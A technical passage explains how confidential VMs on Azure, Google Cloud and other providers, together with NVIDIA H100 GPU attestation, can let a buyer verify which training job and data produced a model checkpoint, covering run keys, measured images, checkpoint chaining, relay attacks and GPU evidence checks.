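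Plain TDX quotes therefore carry no operator signature, as reported. Google also publishes the firmware, so anyone could boot it on a TDX server outside Google's data centers and get a quote with the same MRTD, as noted in the forum post. Schemes such as *Proof of Cloud* (2025) try to prove where a machine is located. A partial remedy is to collect a second signature from the virtual TPM that Google runs for each VM. Phala's *Attestation integration* describes how dstack does this on Google's machines, linking the TPM's evidence to the TDX quote.

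The other report concerns ACPI tables, in which the host describes the machine's hardware to the operating system. These tables can contain small programs, which the kernel runs with access to all of the VM's memory, including its encrypted pages. An attack called BadAML exploits this, and according to the forum post, the company Edgeless Systems reproduced it on a SEV-SNP server. The post also describes Google's tables as arriving through an unmeasured channel. But Google's own list puts ACPI in RTMR0, so an altered table should at least change the quote. Google signs expected values only for the firmware, however, so the buyer has no signed reference value for checking RTMR0.

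The missing operator signature makes this worse. A firm that rents from Google can't control the ACPI tables, but one that boots Google's firmware on its own server could supply tables that alter the weights during training. Its quote would have the right MRTD, kernel and command line, and only RTMR0 would differ. The buyer could rent an A3 herself and read its RTMR0 for comparison, though a firmware update or a different configuration may change the value.

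### The G4's software evidence

On the G4, AMD's hardware only encrypts memory. Google classes the machine as "software attested". The virtual firmware measures itself, and a virtual TPM that the hypervisor manages stores the measurements and signs them with a key that Google certifies.

The TPM's first register, PCR 0, illustrates how much the attestation depends on Google. Three entries determine its value: a text string with the firmware's version number, an identifier for the type of confidential computing, and a separator. The firmware's code isn't among them. Anyone can calculate the value in advance, and Google publishes a short Python program for doing so.

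Google's report on the VM's state has some value for a training claim, because the firm under suspicion can't alter Google's hypervisor. A buyer who trusts Google to report honestly may accept it. But she would be relying on Google's word, since only the GPU's separate report is signed with a chip maker's key.

### The CENSUS evaluation

*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the Athens security company CENSUS, tested whether the processor's and the GPU's evidence work together in practice. The test used an A3 during Google's private preview.

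Its engineers packed the kernel, startup files and command line from the Ubuntu 24.04 cloud image into a single file called a unified kernel image. They then compared the register values they expected with those in a live quote. RTMR1 matched exactly, which means that a customer can predict the value that identifies her kernel and command line. Two other registers stayed at zero, which is normal when the firmware starts a unified image directly, without a separate boot loader. The engineers could reproduce MRTD with Google's tool, but Google doesn't publish the firmware's source. They did not calculate RTMR0 in advance.

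Intel's service for combining the two kinds of evidence did not work on Google Cloud at the time, so CENSUS built its own link. A server inside the VM generated a key pair and placed a hash of its certificate, together with the client's nonce, in the report data of a TDX quote. The client checked the quote, then fetched the GPU's evidence over a connection secured with that certificate. This let the client tell that the quote and the GPU evidence came from the same VM, as long as the server's code behaved as intended.

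CENSUS also found that the GPU's report doesn't cover the driver, which runs on the CPU. The report does include hashes of the GPU's firmware, even the part that the driver loads. A malicious driver could tamper with how the encrypted link to the GPU is set up. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* recommends Secure Boot, which makes the VM load only GPU drivers signed by the operating system's distributor. CENSUS recommends verifying the driver along with the rest of the file system, which also lets the buyer identify exactly which driver ran.

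These results come from one early configuration, and some are out of date. For instance, NVIDIA's driver version 565 crashed the VM's kernel in the tests, and Google now recommends version 580 or later. CENSUS also found a bug while testing Intel's hosted verifier and reported it to Intel. CENSUS's engineers advise customers to compare the fields in the service's signed token with the original quote rather than accept its verdict alone, and that warning still applies.

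### Adding the training job to the evidence

None of these VMs attests the training script, container, dataset or checkpoint by default. In Google's set-up instructions for its GPU machines, the customer boots the VM, logs in, installs the NVIDIA driver and a compiler, changes some settings and reboots. Customers usually install training software the same way, on a disk that the launch measurement doesn't cover.

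Google's Confidential Space is a partial exception. In this managed service, the customer supplies a container and Google signs a token about the machine that runs it. *Google Cloud expands confidential computing for AI workloads* (2026) reports that the service now supports NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100. A firm using the service should check that the token includes the container's hash, and still has to account for the data and the checkpoint.

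On an ordinary VM, the firm should install everything in advance and freeze the result as a read-only disk image. The Linux feature dm-verity can then protect the image by hashing each 4,096-byte block and building a Merkle tree from the hashes. A 20 GB image needs about 160 MB of hashes. The firm puts the root hash on the kernel command line, which the boot process measures. The kernel checks each block against the tree whenever it reads one from the disk, so a host that swaps the training script during the run causes a read error.

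The buyer can now use the quote to check the command line, the command line to get the root hash, and the root hash to check every file in the image, including the script, the libraries and the GPU driver. The startup files must also be measured, because they turn on dm-verity. A unified kernel image ensures this by putting them in the same measured file as the kernel and command line.

All this effort is wasted if the firm can log in as administrator. It could replace the training program in memory, and no register would change. The image has to disable remote login and any other way to get a command prompt. (Azure's runtime claims include a field that shows whether the VM's console is enabled, and a buyer should read it.)

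The command line can also hold other hashes. The firm might add hashes of the container, the training configuration and the base model, and include a startup program in the image that halts if any of them doesn't match. This works for anything the firm can hash before boot. Each new configuration gives a different register value, which the buyer can calculate herself.

For inputs that arrive later, the firm can use a runtime register. On the A3 this is RTMR3. Suppose a program adds the hashes of the container, c, the configuration, t, and the dataset, d, in that order. The register starts at zero and ends as

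   RTMR3 = H(H(H(0 ‖ c) ‖ t) ‖ d)

where H is SHA-384. The buyer takes the three hashes from the VM's event log, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the quote. The log needs no signature, because a false log won't reproduce the register. Google suggests an existing tool, go-eventlog, because the log formats have a known weakness in their event types that catches people who write their own.

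But any program with administrator rights can add an entry. As with the report data, the buyer can rely on an entry only if she trusts the measured code that made it. That code must also record each item before starting it.

Azure's virtual TPM can take runtime entries in the same way. Intel (2025) describes using it with Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture, which hashes files automatically as programs open them. Thousands of files may open in a slightly different order at each boot, so the final value varies and the verifier has to check each log entry. A frozen image is simpler for a VM with one job.

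The checkpoint doesn't exist at boot, so no boot-time measurement can include it. The training program still has to submit the checkpoint's hash through the report data at the end of the run.

### Comparing the platforms

| Claim | Azure H100 (SEV-SNP) | Google A3 (TDX) | Google G4 (SEV) | AWS Nitro | Phala (TDX) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The processor is genuine and in confidential mode | AMD's certificates | Intel's certificates | Google's word | Amazon's word | Intel's certificates |
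| The VM started with known firmware | Hardware report, covering Microsoft's paravisor and UEFI | MRTD, with a value signed by Google | Version string in Google's virtual TPM | Amazon's signed document | MRTD; ask who publishes the expected value |
| The VM booted a known kernel and command line | Virtual TPM | RTMR1 or RTMR2, depending on how it boots | Virtual TPM | Amazon's signed document | Runtime registers |
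| The machine is in the operator's data centre | Azure's certificate for the virtual TPM | Not in the quote | Google's certificate for the virtual TPM | Amazon's signature | Early scheme with human witnesses |
| The GPU is genuine and in confidential mode | Separate NVIDIA report | Separate NVIDIA report | Separate NVIDIA report | No evidence from the GPU maker | Separate NVIDIA report, if the host's GPU supports it |
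| The agreed script and container ran | Firm must add | Firm must add | Firm must add | Firm must add | Ask what dstack records |
| The named data produced the checkpoint | Training program must record | Training program must record | Training program must record | Training program must record | Training program must record |

Before renting, the firm should put these questions to the provider:

- How many GPUs does one VM get, and do all of them run in confidential mode?
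- Whose code does the launch measurement cover, and where can a buyer find the expected value?
- Can the firm boot its own image with its own kernel command line? Google officially supports only two image families on the A3, Ubuntu 22.04 and a version of its Container-Optimized OS. In June 2025 remote attestation stopped working on Google's TDX and SEV-SNP machines for VMs that ran Ubuntu 25.04, so the firm should test the exact image it means to use.
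- Can the firm download the raw quote, the GPU reports, the certificates and the event log? A provider's token gives only the provider's verdict.
- Is the host's firmware up to date? Google announced vulnerabilities in Intel's TDX firmware in February and August 2026, and a buyer may reject a quote from a machine that was still waiting for the fix.
- Can the provider stop the VM in the middle of the run, and how much notice does it give?

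## Binding the checkpoint hash to a key held in the attested machine

The processor can sign a quote as soon as the firm's VM has booted, but the checkpoint doesn't exist until hours later. To connect them, the training program generates a signing key pair, called the run key, inside the VM. The quote covers the public key. The private key never leaves the VM's protected memory and signs a training statement for each checkpoint.

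*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that uses no special hardware and signs every training record with a single key pair managed by the training platform. Whoever controls that platform can sign a record of a run that never took place. If each run's key is instead held in the attested machine, a forger must break into the VM or the processor.

### The procedure

1. **Boot the measured image.** The firm starts its frozen disk image, with the root hash on the kernel command line. The image must not contain any private keys, because the host can read it.

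2. **Check the GPUs.** The program collects a report from each GPU, verifies it, and stops if a check fails. It keeps the raw reports so that others can repeat the check.

3. **Generate the run key.** The private half stays in memory, and the program never writes it to disk.

4. **Fill the report data.** The program hashes the public half together with a nonce and a few other fields.

5. **Obtain the quote.** The firm saves it with its certificates and the event log.

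6. **Train.** The program hashes the base model and the records as it reads them.

7. **Hash the checkpoint in memory.** The program converts the weights into their file format inside protected memory, hashes those bytes, and writes the same bytes to disk. Reading the saved file back to hash it would give the host a chance to swap it.

8. **Sign the training statement.** The run key signs the checkpoint's hash, the input hashes, the step number and a hash of the quote. Standard formats exist for publishing such a record.

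The buyer hashes the file she received and checks that the hash appears in the statement. She then uses the run key to check the statement's signature, confirms that the quote covers that key, and checks the quote's certificates and measurements.

### Fitting the fields into 64 bytes

A 32-byte nonce and a 32-byte public key (the size in Ed25519, a common signature scheme) would fill the report data exactly. That leaves no room for the GPU evidence or a description of the job. A public key on the P-384 curve, another common choice, takes 97 bytes uncompressed and doesn't fit at all. The program therefore puts the fields in a longer record and submits only the record's hash:

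   report data = SHA-512(tag ‖ nonce ‖ SHA-256(P) ‖ SHA-256(G) ‖ SHA-256(J))

P is the public half of the run key. G is the set of GPU reports, which lets a buyer match the GPUs' evidence to the processor's. J is a job description, a file listing the hashes of the configuration, base model and dataset the firm intends to use. Each field is 32 bytes, so the record is 160 bytes long, and its hash is 64 bytes. Because the lengths are fixed, two different lists of fields cannot form the same string when joined. The firm publishes the record alongside the quote.

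The tag is a short, zero-padded string that identifies the digest's purpose, such as "training-run-key-v1". The same VM may request quotes for other purposes, and without a tag, a digest made for one purpose could be mistaken for one made for another. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) uses a tag this way, hashing a label for the server's role with the key material for one connection.

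The formula works without J, but including it commits the firm to a job before the first training step.

The eventual buyer usually can't supply the nonce, so somebody else has to choose it. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest deriving it from a timestamp, but a firm that wants to mislead can falsify the timestamp. A value from a public randomness beacon, which publishes a new random number at regular intervals, would be better because it shows that the processor signed after that number was published.

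The buyer should compute the digest herself, using the public key that verifies the training statement. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) applies the same rule to network connections, where the client rebuilds the digest from the key the server actually used. The buyer should also reject a quote whose report data is empty. In August 2026, the developers of Cocos AI, a confidential computing system, published a critical security advisory because their verifier could accept AMD evidence with this field empty or missing. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists this advisory among more than a dozen about attested connections.

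A correct digest doesn't show where the key came from. Sardar and colleagues note that valid evidence can't establish how software generated a key or whether somebody else has a copy. A reviewer has to read the measured code to find out. The key's secrecy also depends on unpredictable random numbers. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random values from certain forms of the RDSEED instruction while reporting success, and OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, can use that instruction to seed its generator. An attacker who guesses the seed can compute the run key.

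Any other program in the VM that can access the quoting interface is also a risk, because it can submit its own report data. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that two groups of containers on one of the company's machines get the same attestation, because the launch measurement covers only what was present at launch. The firm training the model should run one job per VM and let only the training program request quotes.

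### The Oasis Labs experiment

Oasis Labs' *Verifiable AI* describes a small run that follows most of this procedure. The company used a server with an AMD SEV-SNP processor and an H100. It trained a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices added to a model, to teach Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct a fact from after its knowledge cutoff.

The launch measurement covered the VM's firmware, kernel, startup files and configuration. A startup script checked two disk images, a standard Ubuntu image and one with settings for the experiment, against hashes on the kernel command line. A second script installed NVIDIA's attestation software and verified the GPU. A third received the training job as an archive, checked its hash and ran it. The job generated a key pair, obtained an attestation report containing the key's fingerprint, and trained the adapter. It then used the private key to sign a manifest describing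 the adapter, the base model and the training data.

The job took 30 seconds on average over five trials, compared with 12 seconds on the host without protection. Oasis Labs warns that the result may not hold for jobs of other sizes. Fixed overhead could account for much of the extra 18 seconds in such a short job.

A separate program watched a model repository for new entries. For each one, it made five checks:

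1. The certificates for the chip's endorsement key lead back to AMD's root key.
2. The fields of the report that describe the VM's trusted computing base have acceptable values.
3. The endorsement key signed the report.
4. The VM's public key matches the one in the report.
5. The VM's private key signed the manifest.

If a model passed, the program recorded the model's hashes and a digest of the manifest on the company's blockchain.

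None of the five checks covers the GPU's evidence. The buyer has to rely on the script that verified the GPU inside the VM, which is reasonable only if she has reviewed that script and its hash can be traced to the launch measurement. Oasis Labs also doesn't mention a nonce or explain where the expected hash of the job archive came from. The measurement covers the training script if that hash came from the settings image, but if the hash arrived with the archive, the firm could run a different script without changing the measurement.

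### If someone takes over the VM midway

With a run key, one quote can cover any number of checkpoints. PAL\*M instead requests a fresh quote for each operation, so the quote covers the checkpoint's hash directly.

A program can also extend a runtime register with the hash of each checkpoint and request a quote at the end. *tsm* (Ortiz, 2024) lists Intel TDX, Arm CCA and RISC-V CoVE as designs with such registers. AMD's design has none. Linux 6.16 added an interface for TDX in which each register appears as a file, and a program extends the register by writing 48 bytes to that file (Linux kernel, 2025).

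Suppose the firm saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps of its 9,750-step job. At step 6,500 an intruder takes over the training program through a bug in a data-loading library. The launch measurement doesn't change, so later quotes look normal. The first six checkpoints are genuine, but the rest may contain whatever the intruder wants.

| Design | What the intruder can do | Evidence for the first six checkpoints |
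|---|---|---|
| Run key | Sign any statement, and keep signing after the VM shuts down if he copies the key | Still valid, but he can sign rival statements |
| Fresh quote per checkpoint | Obtain quotes with any report data while he controls the VM | Still valid, but he can obtain rival quotes |
| Runtime register | Add false entries | He can't change or remove their entries in any quote from this boot |

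If two statements about step 3,000 conflict, the buyer can't tell from the signatures which came first. A nonce doesn't help, because the intruder can reuse the one from the genuine statement. The buyer needs an outside record made before the break-in, such as an entry in a public log. The register preserves the order of entries without such a record, but only within one boot. The intruder could restart the VM, exploit the same bug before the first checkpoint, and build a false history from the beginning.

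An attacker who can read the VM's memory but not change it will still learn the run key. On Intel machines, the attacker may also get the key that signs quotes, because SGX and TDX keep that key in main memory, as *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains. Reading memory doesn't expose AMD's signing key in the same way, so a fresh quote for each checkpoint offers more protection on AMD machines.

None of the three designs helps against an attacker who can forge attestation quotes. *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor can do this on AMD machines, and *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates it on Intel machines with a device on the memory bus.

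The firm can combine the designs. The run key signs every statement, and if the processor has a register that the program can extend, the program extends it with each statement's hash. The processor then issues a fresh quote for the checkpoint that the firm releases. Chantasantitam and colleagues generated the processor's and GPU's evidence in about one second during a fine-tuning job of almost four and a half hours, so the firm could get a quote for each of its ten checkpoints with little delay. A run key saves more work when a run produces thousands of checkpoints.

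### Restarts and old checkpoints

When a confidential VM shuts down, it loses its memory and the run key, so each boot normally has its own key and its own quote.

A key broker, a service that releases a secret only to a VM whose attestation it has checked, could preserve one key across boots. All Systems Go!'s *Disk encryption using attestation for Confidential VMs* (2026) describes a broker that releases the same disk key at every boot. This works well for disks, but with a signing key the buyer would have to trust the broker's operator not to use the key to sign its own statements. It is better to generate a new key at each boot and link the statements.

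Each statement includes the hash of the previous statement, along with the hashes and step numbers of the checkpoint that training started from and the new checkpoint. Similarly, in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the attestation for a model's output includes the earlier attestations for the model and the inputs.

The checkpoint hash must cover everything the program needs to resume, including the optimizer state, the state of the random number generators and the position in the dataset. Otherwise the host could combine the weights from one checkpoint with the optimizer state from another. For full fine-tuning with Adam, a resumable checkpoint of the firm's model would take about 112 GB, compared with 16 GB for the weights alone.

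Suppose the VM stops at step 6,500 and the firm starts a new one. The program requests the latest checkpoint, from step 6,000, but the host returns the one from step 3,000. The file is genuine, and so is the signature on its statement. Encrypting the disk doesn't help, because an old file decrypts just as well as a new one. The new VM has no state from the previous boot, so it can't detect that a later checkpoint exists.

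This does real damage if the program reads its position in the dataset from a separate file that gives the step as 6,000. The model then misses 3,000 steps of training, or 48,000 examples, which is almost a full pass over the firm's data. The statements would look like this:

| Statement | Boot | Starting checkpoint | Starting step | New checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Base model | 0 | Hash of step 3,000 |
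| B | 1 | Hash of step 3,000 | 3,000 | Hash of step 6,000 |
| C | 2 | Hash of step 3,000 | 6,000 | Hash of step 9,750 |

The buyer follows the hashes back from the final checkpoint. Statement C gives the starting step as 6,000, but the starting hash belongs to step 3,000, so she knows something went wrong. The program can prevent this mismatch by taking the step number and dataset position only from the hashed checkpoint. It should also verify the earlier statement and its quote before loading anything. Otherwise, the host could supply weights that no attested run produced, and the buyer would reach a hash with no matching statement.

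A program that resumes correctly from step 3,000 repeats the lost work. Statement C would then give the starting step as 3,000, and A and C would describe a complete and honest run. But the firm could also deliberately restart from step 3,000 several times and publish only the result it likes best. A buyer who receives A and C cannot know that B exists unless the firm had to log each statement when the program signed it. Fixing the sampler's seed limits what the firm can gain, since the repeated runs would differ only through small variations in GPU arithmetic.

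### Sending data and keys to the right machine

Some runs also need a live connection to the VM. For example, a publisher may license its records to the firm on condition that they go only to an attested VM. Before sending the records or their decryption key, the publisher checks the VM's evidence over an attested connection that uses TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic. The server typically links the evidence to the connection by putting a hash of its connection key in the report data.

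Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) found in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that this link doesn't show which machine is at the other end of the connection. In ordinary TLS, a certificate ties the server's key to a name. Intel's RA-TLS and a draft internet standard both used attestation evidence instead, so the client learned what software the server was running but not whose server it was. An attacker could therefore redirect the connection to any machine that ran the same software in protected hardware, which is called a diversion attack.

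Suppose the attacker has a genuine TDX server whose memory he can read, and boots the firm's image on it. He then redirects the publisher's connection to this server. The quote is valid, the measurements match and the report data contains the right connection key, so the publisher sends the records. Sardar and colleagues warn that one compromised machine anywhere in the world could break the security of all such connections.

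Relay attacks are a separate problem, in which the attacker forwards evidence from the genuine VM and the client accepts it for a connection that ends at the attacker's machine. *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) uses ProVerif, a tool that searches for attacks on protocols, to test seven ways to fill the report data. These included the client's nonce, the server's public key, a value derived from the opening messages, and several combinations. All seven were open to relay attacks. The finding became CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10, and the draft standard was withdrawn in July 2026.

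When the report data includes the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key. Researchers disagree somewhat about how hard that is to get. Sakurai argues that, software bugs aside, stealing a key generated inside the VM would take a physical attack. Sardar and colleagues also count weak random numbers, faulty software and keys supplied from outside as risks. The broader list is safer to assume for a training VM, which runs a lot of code that wasn't written to protect keys.

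Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, a response from a confidential computing vendor, argues that the researchers broke one way of building connections, not remote attestation itself. That is correct, and it explains why the training statement is largely unaffected. The buyer checks signatures on files and needs no connection to the VM. An attacker who diverts a connection doesn't get the run key if the VM generated it. If the firm created the key elsewhere and sent it to the VM, a diverted connection could deliver it to the attacker, who could then sign statements for any checkpoint.

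The publisher's records are at greater risk, because a key broker that checks only measurements would also release the decryption key to the attacker's server. An honest run could still happen on the firm's VM, so the training statement would not reveal the leak.

Sardar recommends completing the TLS handshake, so that the client has authenticated the server, before exchanging evidence linked to that connection. As of April 2026, there were no known attacks on this approach. But it doesn't protect the publisher from the firm, which holds the server's certificate and could install it on a second machine.

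To rule out a second machine, the publisher can check the processor's unique identifier. In Sakurai's design, the organization that operates the machines signs a certificate for each processor's identifier, and the client checks that the identifier in the verified evidence matches the certified one. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on TDX. Intel offers a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its own processors. With a cloud operator's certificate, the publisher knows the records are going to a machine in that operator's care. If the firm owns the machine and signs the certificate itself, the publisher still has to trust the firm not to tap the memory.

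## Checking the GPU's evidence

The firm's training program has to verify the GPU's report before it requests the processor's quote. The report consists mostly of hashes, so the verifier has to compare them with the reference values for the exact driver and firmware versions. It also has to trace the signing key back to NVIDIA and ask NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates.

### From the fused key to a signed report

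Only a security processor on the GPU can use the chip's built-in key, which NVIDIA calls the device identity key. (NVIDIA's talks and patents disagree about which of two security processors handles attestation. Gu and colleagues point out that both are inside the trusted part of the chip, so the answer makes no difference to security.)

The GPU signs reports with an attestation key, not its device identity key. When the GPU starts, code fixed in its read-only memory loads and authenticates the first firmware. The GPU then derives the attestation key and uses the device identity key to sign a certificate for it. The derivation uses the firmware's measurements, so different firmware leads to a different attestation key. The firm should save the certificates with every report, because certificates fetched after a firmware update may not match an older report.

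The full chain has five certificates. The GPU supplies the attestation certificate, which contains the public key for checking the report, and the device identity certificate, which identifies the individual GPU. The driver supplies NVIDIA's provisioner, model and root certificates. A malicious driver could supply a chain that ends in its own root, so the verifier discards the root it receives and uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root. It then checks each signature up to the root and asks NVIDIA whether any certificates have been revoked, using the standard Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).

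If the chain passes, the program requests the report itself. It sends the GPU a 32-byte nonce, and the GPU returns the signed report.

By this time the driver and the GPU share a secret, which they set up while the driver was starting. They did this using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry protocol for authenticating devices and encrypting traffic to them. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from this secret: six for the GPU's control processor, six for its security processor, and 32 for the eight engines that copy data in and out of GPU memory. Each copy channel keeps a counter, so an old encrypted message fails authentication if the host replays it.

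Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the content of its calls to the control processor but leaves much of the accompanying metadata readable and unprotected, including the pointers that mark positions in the queue. A hostile host could change these pointers to reorder, repeat or drop calls, which the researchers say may partly undermine the integrity of execution.

Once the report passes, software in the VM switches the GPU to a "ready" state. CENSUS found that the GPU ran no workloads until then, and that the VM had to repeat the step after every reboot. The report doesn't record this state, so the buyer has to rely on the measured startup code to make the switch only after a successful check.

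### Finding the reference values

NVIDIA publishes its reference values in reference integrity manifests (RIMs), signed files that list the measurements genuine firmware or a genuine driver should produce. The verifier needs one RIM for the driver and another for the VBIOS, the firmware stored with the GPU. It builds their identifiers from the version information in the report and downloads the RIMs from NVIDIA's RIM Service. For example, the RIM for driver 535.104.05 on an H100 has the identifier NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05. Anyone can get the full list of identifiers from the service, according to the IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API*, so the firm can check that its driver has a RIM before renting the machine.

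NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* shows a driver RIM as an XML file with numbered entries. Each entry is marked active or inactive and has a 48-byte SHA-384 hash. The verifier checks the signature and certificates on both RIMs, again using its own copy of the root, and combines their active entries into one list. The check fails if both RIMs have an active entry for the same index. Otherwise, the verifier compares each entry with the measurement at the same index in the report.

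The RIM's entries have names like "Measurement_1", with no description of the component, so a buyer who learns that one index doesn't match can't tell from it what changed.

The name "driver RIM" is also misleading. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reports that the driver RIM check still passed after they compiled and loaded a modified kernel driver. The reply explains that the GPU measures only the firmware the driver loads onto it, so the frozen disk image has to cover the driver itself.

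A mismatch can also be harmless. NVIDIA repairs some Hopper GPUs by permanently disabling faulty memory channels, and this changes the measurements. Several 550-series drivers older than 550.127.05 don't recognize the change, so a repaired GPU fails attestation. The firm should upgrade the driver rather than ask the buyer to ignore the mismatch, because the buyer can't tell this case from tampering.

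### Who performs the check

The IETF's attestation architecture describes two ways for a relying party to get a verifier's result. In the passport pattern, the machine sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a signed result, and shows that result to anyone who asks. In the background-check pattern, the machine gives its evidence to the relying party, which asks a verifier of its choice to appraise it.

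Both are in commercial use. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a service for running language models in confidential VMs. On Intel machines, the VM gets a passport from Intel. On AMD machines, software on the customer's side sends a fresh nonce, checks AMD's evidence itself, and sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA.

The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) is a cloud service that accepts a GPU report, its certificates and the nonce. It performs the whole check and returns an overall token and a token with detailed claims for each GPU, all as signed JSON files. The overall token includes a hash of each GPU's claims, which the buyer should recompute so that nobody can substitute claims about a different GPU. NVIDIA runs the service in a protected enclave and collects the caller's IP address and the certificates that identify the GPU. Callers without an API key have faced rate limits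 since August 2025. NVIDIA bars production use under its research terms, so a firm that sells checkpoints will probably need a commercial licence.

NVIDIA also provides a local verifier, which makes the same comparisons on the user's computer. It still uses the RIM and OCSP services, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, although NVIDIA's *Integration Options* advertises it as having no network dependencies after setup. A site with no internet connection needs Trust Outpost, an on-premises system that stores copies of the RIM and OCSP data and requires an agreement with NVIDIA.

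NVIDIA's *GPU Evidence Verification* recommends running the local verifier only in protected hardware connected to the GPU or in a secure remote service, because an administrator of an ordinary host could tamper with the verifier. The firm's confidential VM qualifies. If the VM's image has no general network access, the host can pass it the RIMs and revocation replies, since the host can't forge NVIDIA's signatures on them.

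Intel Trust Authority accepts the processor's and the GPU's evidence together. It checks the TDX quote itself and normally forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS. After verifying NVIDIA's token, it copies the claims into a token that Intel signs. If NRAS is unavailable, Intel issues no token. Intel can use a local NVIDIA verifier instead of NRAS, but this still needs NVIDIA's reference values and revocation data.

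| | NVIDIA's remote service | Local verifier | Intel Trust Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns what | NVIDIA learns which GPU it is and the caller's IP address | NVIDIA sees which certificates and versions the verifier asks about | Intel receives the quote and the GPU evidence; NVIDIA normally receives the GPU evidence |
| What must be online | NRAS | NVIDIA's RIM and OCSP services, or a local copy of their data | Intel's service and NVIDIA's services |
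| Who can be offline | The buyer, until she reads the token | The training VM, if the buyer checks saved evidence | The buyer, until she reads the token |
| Signature the buyer relies on | NVIDIA's, on the token | NVIDIA's, on the certificates and RIMs | Intel's, on the combined token |

None of these services receives the dataset or the checkpoint. The buyer must trust NVIDIA whichever service she chooses, because NVIDIA alone decides which GPUs and firmware are genuine. With the local verifier, she must also trust the computer it runs on. With Intel's service, she must also trust Intel to copy NVIDIA's findings correctly. Cohere describes an Intel service that partly addresses this concern by supplying SGX quotes to show that unmodified code issued a token.

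The firm should both save the raw evidence and get a signed token when the run starts. The evidence lets the buyer repeat the check with a verifier she controls. The token gives her a date signed by someone other than the firm. The token in Intel's sample expires five minutes after issue, so by March it serves only as a record of what Intel found in January.

### Showing that this GPU served this VM

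Suppose the firm owns two machines. Machine A runs the measured VM but has a GPU with altered firmware. Machine B has a genuine, idle H100 in confidential mode. The firm sends A's nonce to B, then gives the buyer a valid quote from A and a valid GPU report from B. Both contain the right nonce, although B's GPU did none of the training.

Neither document would reveal this, because the processor's quote doesn't identify a GPU and the GPU's report doesn't identify a VM. Intel's combined token doesn't prove that the two are on the same machine either, because according to Intel's documentation, the GPU can be on a remote server. Three measures are meant to link the quote to the report.

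The first is a shared nonce, which prevents the firm from using last month's GPU report. If the nonce comes from a public randomness beacon, however, many runs may use the same value, and their GPU reports would be interchangeable. The program can avoid this by generating the run key before it checks the GPU and deriving the GPU's nonce from both:

   GPU nonce = SHA-256(tag ‖ nonce ‖ SHA-256(P))

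P is again the public half of the run key, and the tag should differ from the one used in the report data. The GPU's report now commits to the run key, and the quote commits to the GPU's report through the hash of G in the report data. But the firm could still send the derived nonce to machine B.

The measured guest software makes it harder for the firm to substitute a report from machine B. The program in the frozen image gets the report from its own driver, verifies it and trains only if the report passes. The buyer can confirm from the quote that this program and driver were in the image, so the firm can't simply hand the program a file from machine B. CENSUS's test depended even more on the guest software, because the server in the VM also chose the GPU's nonce, and the client had to trust the server's code to use a fresh one.

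The host still controls the connection between the VM and the GPU, so it could present a fake GPU that forwards the driver's messages to machine B. If the fake device also forwards the secure session's setup, only the driver and B's GPU learn the keys, so the fake device can't read the traffic or alter it undetected. The training then runs on a genuine GPU, but in a different place.

A fake device is more dangerous if it sets up its own session and forwards only the request for a report to a real GPU. The driver must check that the GPU that signed the report also holds the session keys. As Gu and colleagues describe it, the report contains hashes and version identifiers but nothing that identifies the session, so the buyer can't check this herself. Researchers have demonstrated that GPU evidence from another computer can be reused.

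Standards for combined evidence are still drafts. Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, propose a token format for TDX machines with NVIDIA GPUs on Azure. An optional field, `ear_all_submods_bound`, records whether the verifier could prove that all the components belong together, with the values true, false and unknown. The draft doesn't prescribe a test for setting it. A buyer should treat "unknown" or a missing field as a failure, and ask the verifier's operator what "true" is based on. The draft also assumes that nobody adds a GPU after the check and that GPUs don't share confidential data directly. The second assumption rules out most training on several GPUs.

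The IETF's *Composite Platform Attestation* (2026), another draft, has one trusted component sign a token containing hashes of every device's evidence. The firm already does much the same with G in its report data.

### Writing the acceptance policy

An acceptance policy is the list of conditions that the evidence must meet. The firm and the buyer should agree on it before the run, because afterwards the firm has an incentive to argue that a failed check is unimportant. The list below is a possible policy for the firm's job on one H100. Its claim names come from version 3.0 of NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, without the "x-nvidia-" prefix that most of them have.

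1. There is exactly one GPU, its `hwmodel` is the agreed model, and `overall-att-result` is true.
2. `eat_nonce` equals the GPU nonce that the buyer calculates, and `gpu-attestation-report-nonce-match` is true.
3. `gpu-attestation-report-signature-verified` is true. The GPU's certificates are valid, their OCSP status is "good", and `gpu-attestation-report-cert-chain-fwid-match` is true. The last claim confirms that the certificate and the report identify the same firmware.
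4. Both RIMs have valid signatures and certificates, and `gpu-driver-rim-version-match` and `gpu-vbios-rim-version-match` are true.
5. The driver and VBIOS versions are on an agreed list.
6. `measres` is "success", `secboot` is true and `dbgstat` is "disabled".
7. `attestation-warning` is empty.
8. The processor's quote has the expected measurements and report data, debugging is off, and the status of its trusted computing base is acceptable.

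The agreed list of versions can start from NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, which shows supported combinations of GPU, VBIOS and driver. The buyer can then remove any version she considers too old.

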